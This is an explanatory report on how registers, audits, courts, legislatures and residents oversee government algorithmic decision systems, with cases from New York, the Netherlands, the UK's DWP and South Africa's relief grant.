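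Germany has no federal register of AI systems. Peljto and colleagues turned a proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms that publish information about such systems. The платforms fell short mainly in documenting training data and in risk assessments. Neither platform is a comprehensive public register, so the findings are better evidence of what Germany lacks than of how well a register can work.

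The Netherlands has more experience. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that over half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Regulators and campaign groups told her the information was of limited use. But filling in the forms, which she called "meaningful box-ticking", made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. Entries can also be misleading, like Amsterdam's for its abandoned welfare model.

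The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will have gaps too. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go in a section closed to the public. The European Commission's guidelines also list logistic regression, a common way to calculate risk scores, as an example of a method that isn't AI. Peljto and colleagues report concern that rule-based scoring could fall outside the database, even though simple systems can do serious harm, as the Dutch student-grant score did.

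### A register that names the target

New York City's own agencies report their tools under a different law, Local Law 35. The latest report, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 55 tools a year earlier. Its child welfare entries are unusually informative because they state what each model predicts.

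For example, the city's child welfare agency has 100 housing vouchers for families who receive its prevention services. A model helps find candidates by predicting which families will apply for homeless shelter and qualify for it within 12 months. Readers of the entry can see that this target misses families who move in with relatives and never apply for shelter. According to the entry, the model is only one of several ways to find families, and a service provider assesses each family's needs before offering a voucher.

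Another model ranks about 50,000 child protection investigations a year so that a quality assurance unit can review the 3,000 or so with the highest predicted risk of severe harm. The agency defines severe harm as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. This definition counts abuse only if somebody reports it and an investigator confirms it, so a reader can ask whether some families are more likely to be reported than others.

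Neither entry contains accuracy figures or results for different groups, so the city's register lets people question what the models are meant to do but not find out how well they do it. The published audits of hiring tools contain plenty of rates but often don't identify the job. Checking whether a system serves an intended value requires information about both its purpose and its performance.

The list also depends on agencies reporting their own tools. A follow-up review by the Comptroller found that the list was still incomplete and that some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

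### What vendors tell public buyers

Public bodies buy most of their AI systems, so they often know only what the vendor tells them. In Barcelona, the recruitment platform's vendor gave the employment agency no results from fairness tests, if it had run any.

Many American cities, counties and states ask vendors to complete the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public organisations. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had experts review 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need to assess a system. Vendors often saw the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation. Some completed forms are public, so a candid answer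 about a weakness could reach competitors or lawyers. The coalition checks mainly that the forms are complete, leaving each buyer to judge whether the answers are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation with vendors. City officials who read "we test regularly for bias" can ask which groups the vendor compared, request the results and make the purchase depend on them. But many local governments have nobody who could interpret the reply.

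### Paperwork or scrutiny?

Critics of registers, including Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, warn of "ethics theater", in which visible but hollow measures create a false sense of oversight. The repeated Justice Department sentence and the audit with random scores fit that description well. It is also hard to identify a system that these duties have made fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

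Yet the critics found many of these faults in documents that the duties had forced organisations to publish. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because the companies had posted their audits. Das and colleagues could show that Veterans Affairs had stopped disclosing a score's use of race because the 2024 inventory was still available. They also found that the Department of Homeland Security had changed its account of Hurricane Score, a tool that can affect how strict a person's requirements are. In its 2024 entry, the department mentioned bias and a way to contest the outcome. In its 2025 entry, it mentioned neither bias nor country of origin, which had been one of the model's features, and stated that the law ruled out an appeal. The department retired the tool in July 2026, though the study doesn't link that decision to the disclosures.

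Disclosure has therefore helped outsiders who have time and expertise. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing the hiring audits, partly because employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. A job applicant or benefit claimant can't do that work. The team recommends a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for every tool. These would cost little compared with the audits.

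### Which parts of a duty matter

No study has compared similar duties with and without a particular feature, so the best evidence comes from how existing duties have failed. The most damaging weakness is probably that organisations decide for themselves whether a duty applies to them. This let New York employers disclose nothing without visibly breaking the law, and let federal agencies reclassify systems to avoid questions about monitoring and appeals. A regulator could instead keep its own list of covered systems, or require a signed explanation from anyone who claims an exemption.

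It also helps if the law specifies what auditors must measure. New York's impact ratio is crude, but it allowed researchers to compare 116 audits, whereas a requirement to "assess impact" can produce answers that can't be compared. Setting a pass mark is riskier when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. If Local Law 144 had banned tools with ratios below 0.8, employers with low ratios would have had even more reason to decide that it didn't. A pass mark would work better if someone other than the employer decided which tools the law covers.

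Auditors need data that the organisation under audit often doesn't have. New York can regulate local employers but not vendors based elsewhere, and neither an employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data. A public body buying a system can require this access in the contract.

Formal independence achieved less than a second review by someone with different incentives. New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays them. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" various standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which it had failed one. The Comptroller, who answered to neither the employers nor DCWP, found far more problems than DCWP had in the same documents.

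A disclosure law needs to make silence riskier than disclosure. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes a bad result risks a lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing has so far faced little risk. As of their 2025 paper, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP. Higher fines for failing to publish, or some legal protection for employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool, would give employers more reason to disclose.

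New York City has passed laws that would give its agencies a stronger duty. New York City Council (2025) announced mandatory citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation. An Office of Algorithmic Accountability would examine agencies' tools, handle complaints from the public and take corrective action. The Council wants the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions for it, but by late August the city had announced nothing further about its work.

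The housing voucher model would be a good early case for the office. It could require the child welfare agency to publish, for each ethnic group, how many of the families who later entered a shelter had ranked near the top of the list. Someone outside the agency could check those figures against case records. The office could also ask the agency to justify using shelter applications as the sign of need, and invite families who have doubled up with relatives to respond.

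## Who is competent to confirm the match?

To judge the housing voucher model, New York's new office would need people who can calculate error rates, people who know how families end up in shelters, and lawyers who know what the city is allowed to do. It would also need someone with the authority to say whether the city meant to help families who have moved in with relatives. A single institution seldom has all four kinds of competence. The table is a rough judgement of who has which.

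| | Statistics | Knowledge of the service | Law | Authority to say what was intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Usually | Learns it during an audit | Yes | No |
| Court | Relies on experts | Relies on the parties | Yes | Can settle what the law means |
| Parliament or council | Seldom | Some members | With advisers | Can state the aim or change it |
| Agency staff | Varies widely | Yes | Some | Only where the law leaves them the choice |
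| Journalists | A few teams | Learn it from sources | Some | No |
| Commercial auditors | Yes | Seldom | Some | No |
| Affected residents | Seldom | Yes, as users | Seldom | Only through a vote or consultation |

### National audit offices

A national audit office examines how government departments spend money and perform, and it works independently of ministers. The Netherlands Court of Audit has been one of the most active in auditing algorithms. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), its auditors concluded that algorithms were "not a black box for us" because they had been able to assess every one they identified. They had asked ministries for their most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms. Of the 86 listed, 29 made decisions automatically, all in simple administrative tasks. The auditors found no fully self-learning systems. Because no specific audit tools existed, they also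 wrote their own framework and tried it on three algorithms.

That conclusion covers only what the ministries reported, and almost none of them kept a full list of their algorithms. Reading an algorithm also doesn't reveal its effects. The simple risk score for Dutch student grants was in use during the audit, and its discrimination was still unnoticed.

The Netherlands Court of Audit then examined nine algorithms more closely. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks and poor control over performance. Some agencies had no clear agreement on what the algorithm should be able to do, which leaves an auditor with nothing to compare its behaviour with.

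By 2024 there were too many systems for this approach. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which 167 were still experimental. At nine systems per audit, the office would need 49 audits to cover them. The organisations said they had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems, and the auditors saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Cities get even less scrutiny. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that only a few local audit bodies study AI, and only sporadically.

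Auditors also need a shared vocabulary. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, published in INTOSAI Journal, the journal of the world's public audit offices, describes how lawyers, IT staff and data scientists define even "bias" and "algorithm" differently. A statistician may call any systematic error a bias, while a lawyer may mean unlawful discrimination, so both could sign a report that finds "no bias" and disagree about what it means.

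The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since May 2022 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable early payments of the country's main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports DWP's finding that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control sample. It also reports that the model over-referred older claimants and people who were not UK nationals, according to DWP's own fairness analysis.

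Whether "over-referred" is the right word depends on the measure. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the same analysis in more detail. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected the flagged requests equally often in both groups. If staff judged both groups by the same standard, the share of flags that were wrong (the false discovery rate) was about equal. The model also flagged older claimants more often, and those flags were less often right, so it treated them worse on both measures. An audit office can report all of this, but it has no authority to decide which measure Parliament wanted. The National Audit Act 1983 doesn't entitle the UK office to question the merits of policy objectives.

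Audit offices also spend much of their time on questions other than whether a system matches the intended values. In October 2026 the UK's National Audit Office published *DWP's approach to innovation*, which examined the department's vision, culture, appetite for risk and approach to evaluation, along with six examples. It concluded that DWP had many of the building blocks for innovating well. This is a judgement about management, and a well-managed department can still train a model on the wrong target.

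### A court and a relief grant

A court can settle what a law means, which is sometimes enough to show that a system breaks it. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people who have no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how applicants were vetted in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. In many cases, the software's result was final. One test for income was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, even if it was a loan or money meant for someone else.

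In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The system applied fixed rules and did not learn from past cases. It counted loans as income, a fault that a lawyer could find without measuring an error rate.

The harm is harder to measure. The government estimated that the target group was 18.3 million people, but the number receiving the grant fell from an initial 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022. The fall alone doesn't show how many of those who lost the grant were entitled to it. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people, with an error rate of 33%, and that the state rejected 99% of appeals.

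A judge would have to ask whether the 33% is a share of refusals or of entitled people. Suppose the state correctly approves 6 million people and refuses 3 million. If a third of the refusals are wrong, 1 million people were wrongly refused a grant. If the state refuses a third of all entitled people, then 9 million people are entitled and all 3 million refusals are wrong.

On the first reading, the two figures together are strong evidence that the appeals process was inaccurate. If a third of the people who appealed were entitled to the grant, an accurate process would have reversed about a third of the appealed refusals, but this one reversed 1%.

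The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The online-only regulations were by then more than four years old. The judges asked whether an online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access, and they reserved judgment. They can decide whether the state may exclude people in this way, but they have much less authority over how much it should spend on poverty.

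Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, argue that both courts and Parliament in the UK appear outdated for this work, partly because harm often has to come to light before anyone examines a system. They propose compulsory impact assessments before deployment. They would also make algorithmic auditing part of the duty of candour, which requires a public body to give a court the relevant facts when someone challenges its decision. Judges would then get statistics they now often lack, but only after somebody had sued.

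### What Parliament learned about benefit checks

A parliament can say what a law is for, or change it, but its members depend on other people for facts. The UK's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, explains that the committee had drawn on the charity's evidence and that DWP then agreed to publish its analysis of bias. The figures on older claimants and non-UK nationals came out in July 2025, three years after the model's launch.

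In December 2025 DWP told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 risky requests that staff then rejected. Trendall calculates that this is under 0.2% of the advances DWP pays each year. Elected members are well placed to decide whether such a saving justifies the extra checks on older people. They can't yet weigh the effect on most other groups, because DWP has fully measured the potential for discrimination only by age. Amnesty International told the committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

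Members have learned less from written questions. In December 2024 a minister said that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a Universal Credit claim is accurate (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were for each protected group. DWP answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

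Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Each of these statements may have been accurate when DWP made it, since a case review isn't a fraud investigation and the advances model also sends requests to staff for review. So an MP who doesn't know the department's categories can ask a sensible question and learn nothing about the models they meant to ask about.

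### Staff, reporters and hired auditors

Agency staff know what a label records and which cases cause trouble. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, senior official Neil Couling promised that analysts who did not run the system would oversee DWP's bias analyses, to make them more independent. Couling expected publication to reassure Parliament, but the analysis revealed unfavourable gaps, which is some evidence that the analysts did their job. They still worked for the department whose model they were checking, and they couldn't test for bias on characteristics the department had not recorded.

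Many public bodies lack analysts who can confirm that an automated decision system matches the values the authority intends. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the British public sector needs more people with the right digital skills and depends on a small number of large suppliers.

Journalists and campaigners can ask questions that an agency would rather avoid. May (2026), in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*, describes how the investigative organisation Open Secrets obtained documents on the relief grant showing that the state had contracted commercial banks to verify applicants' incomes. Applicants could then see who was helping to judge them, though contracts don't show how often the checks are wrong. Reporters can measure the error rate only if an agency cooperates, as Amsterdam did.

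Commercial auditors often have the best statistical skills, but the client usually defines the question. New York's hiring audits show that a formally independent auditor may establish little when the client also supplies the data and pays for the audit.

### What residents notice

People who use a service may notice harms that officials miss. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested how well non-experts recognise harms. They recruited 110 people online and gave each up to three of 13 short descriptions of government systems. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and chose from a list the groups that the system might harm. The researchers compared these choices with their own answer key.

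In 81.5% of responses, the participant chose at least one group in the key, but random guessing could also score high on this measure. If the list had 12 groups and four were correct, someone who ticked three at random would hit at least one about 75% of the time. A better measure is the share of groups in the key that participants found, which averaged about 52%. Three random ticks would find 25% on average.

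When race or national origin was relevant, participants identified it at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. Amsterdam's bias analysis also left out whether applicants had children, and DWP's model treated older claimants worse. A panel of residents might therefore overlook the same groups as the experts.

Participants' risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of severity in the researchers' ratings. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were online workers with no personal stake in the systems, and that first seeing a worked example by a fictional social worker may have steered them towards concerns about inequality. They also acknowledge that participants worked alone, whereas a real panel would discuss the case.

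Participants largely agreed on some broad principles. For example, 74% rejected the idea that AI should base decisions on objective data alone. Such agreement can help a council decide what it values, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether a 2-point gap between groups is acceptable.

### Must staff be able to verify the system?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a public agency should use AI only if the staff whose work it supports can verify that it functions correctly. They also require that clear lines of responsibility lead to human beings and that the AI not weaken the agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

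Their best argument is about responsibility. A democracy controls its officials partly by rewarding and punishing them, but software doesn't respond to punishment. If a caseworker cannot tell whether a score is right, it is unfair to blame her for following it, and no one may end up being held responsible. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement that lets responsibility disappear this way an "ethics sink". They argue that it results from choices about the technology and the institution, so a public body can avoid it.

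The condition works well for errors in a single file. A caseworker can see that the software has counted a loan as income, but she can't see a gap of 2 percentage points between men and women, because detecting it takes findings on about 3,800 people of each sex and she sees mainly the cases that reach her desk. Few learned systems would meet the condition if "staff" means each user. If "staff" means the agency as a whole, the agency can meet it by employing a unit that samples unflagged cases and compares groups. The second reading is more practical, though many agencies would still fail it.

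Verification also assumes that someone has defined what "correctly" means. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a rule about staff competence would not have helped officials see that the aim itself was too harsh.

### Can technical checks replace procedure?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) argues that American law has long checked expert agencies' procedures because judges could not check the substance of their decisions. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Procedural requirements then accumulated, and a recent change to a single number in an air quality standard took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments.

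Caputo proposes three rules for agencies that use AI:

- They keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.
- A change to a model that amounts to a change in the rule it applies requires a new legal process.
- Courts give weight to an agency's decision if it has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. He also speculates that research on how models work internally, and on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, might one day let overseers verify the substance of a decision directly and rely less on procedure.

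An auditor can already give a model the same file twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and repeat the test 10,000 times. Nobody can do that with a caseworker, who would remember the file. Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own biases, which correct procedure had not exposed.

The phrase "set standards" is the weak point, because a judge who defers to an audit also accepts the measure and target it uses. Inspecting a model's internal workings might confirm that it looks for overclaimed tax credits, but could not establish whether the IRS should be looking for them.

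Critics of technical verification argue that if a law leaves a value open, no technique can discover what the law requires, because there is no fact to discover. Schmitz and Bryson cite older work that supports this view. Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon argued that no set of instructions can cover every case, so officials have to fill out vague laws as they apply them. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka considers it an advantage that officials bring different moral outlooks to this work, because they correct one another. A single verified model would replace those differences with one reading of the law.

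A test can't choose between two lawful readings of a value, as critics say, but it can rule out systems that fit neither. People who disagree about what counts as income may still agree that a loan doesn't. An auditor can also test a system under several readings. Suppose a council can't decide whether "neediest" means the sickest, the poorest or those longest without a home. If a housing system fails the neediest households under all three definitions, the council can reject it without settling the argument. If the system does well under all three, the argument may hardly matter. This approach works less well for fairness measures, because no realistic system can satisfy all of them when base rates differ between groups.

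### Could an AI system do the checking?

An AI system could do much of the work that auditors lack time for. It could read 433 sets of documents, compare each decision system's target with the statute and list the cases where they seem to differ. Caputo thinks current AI systems could support his three rules through retrieval, summaries, classification and structured evaluation, provided somebody tests them in each field. He offers a design but no trial results.

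The evidence on related tasks is mixed. The work on crime data and Dutch student grants showed that ordinary statistical programs are already good at finding groups that a system treats differently. Language models have done worse on tasks that need judgement, as in the Canadian child welfare study. The hiring tests showed that a checker who relied on a model's written reasons could also miss bias. Newer models are much more capable than those studied and would probably do the calculations and the reading better.

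An audit office could test how well an AI detects faults by planting some. It could take the records of 100 systems, introduce a known fault into 50 of them, such as a wrong target or mislabelled files for one group, and count how many faults the AI finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Human auditors could take the same test.

Even a more capable checker faces what philosophers call a regress. To check whether a housing system serves "the neediest", the checker needs its own reading of "neediest". Somebody then has to confirm that reading using their own, and so on. Adding more checkers may not help. If a system decides 10% of cases wrongly and a checker catches 90% of the errors it can recognise, at least 1% of all cases will have uncaught errors, and more will if there are errors the checker can't recognise.

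| | Errors left after one checker | After a second, similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| The checkers share none of the system's misreadings | 1% of cases | 0.1% |
| Half the errors come from a misreading that they share | 5.5% | 5.05% |

In the second row, the system and both checkers misunderstand "neediest" in the same way, so neither checker will ever object to the 5% of cases that are wrong for this reason. The table assumes the two checkers miss other errors independently. A shared misreading is more likely if the checker and the system come from the same vendor or learned from similar text.

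This regress ends when someone with authority accepts an interpretation. A council can decide 20 difficult housing cases itself, and an auditor can compare the checker's answers with the council's. If they agree, this confirms the interpretation for those cases and others much like them. For a kind of household the council never considered, the checker is extrapolating again, so the council has to decide. Human auditors face the same regress, but it causes them less trouble because courts and elected bodies routinely settle such questions for them. An AI checker would need to be able to refer questions to those bodies too.

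### Who can confirm which decisions

None of these bodies has all four kinds of competence, but in the UK several of them together found faults. A charity supplied evidence, a committee demanded an analysis, the department calculated the gaps and the audit office reported them. But no one has said which gaps Parliament would accept, so no one has been able to confirm that the advances model matches what Parliament intended.

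A combination of institutions is most likely to be able to confirm the match when the law gives a fairly definite answer in each case, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit. An audit office can investigate a random sample of approvals and refusals, and a court can settle disputes about what counts as income. If the legislature has also said how many errors it will tolerate, the audit office can do most of the checking alone.

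Confirming the match requires more when a system chooses whom to investigate. An elected body has to adopt a fairness measure and a tolerance before anyone sees the results. The agency must then record outcomes by group, investigate some people the system did not flag, and give an outside auditor access to those records. The auditor could then confirm that the system met the adopted measure over a given period. Critics could still object that the elected body chose badly, and they could take that objection to the elected body, which is responsible for the choice.

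When an authority shares out scarce help such as housing, it often has competing aims that nobody has ranked. Auditors can't confirm a match until the elected body ranks them, preferably after hearing from caseworkers and people who need the help. Even then, the cases with an agreed answer will be only some of those that come up.

The match is hardest to confirm for decisions such as whether to take a child into care. The law typically requires a decision based on what is best for the child, which depends on details that may appear in no other case. An audit can reveal that an agency removes children from one group more often than from another in similar circumstances, but it cannot confirm that removing a particular child was right. That confirmation requires an official who gives reasons and a court that can hear the family's response.
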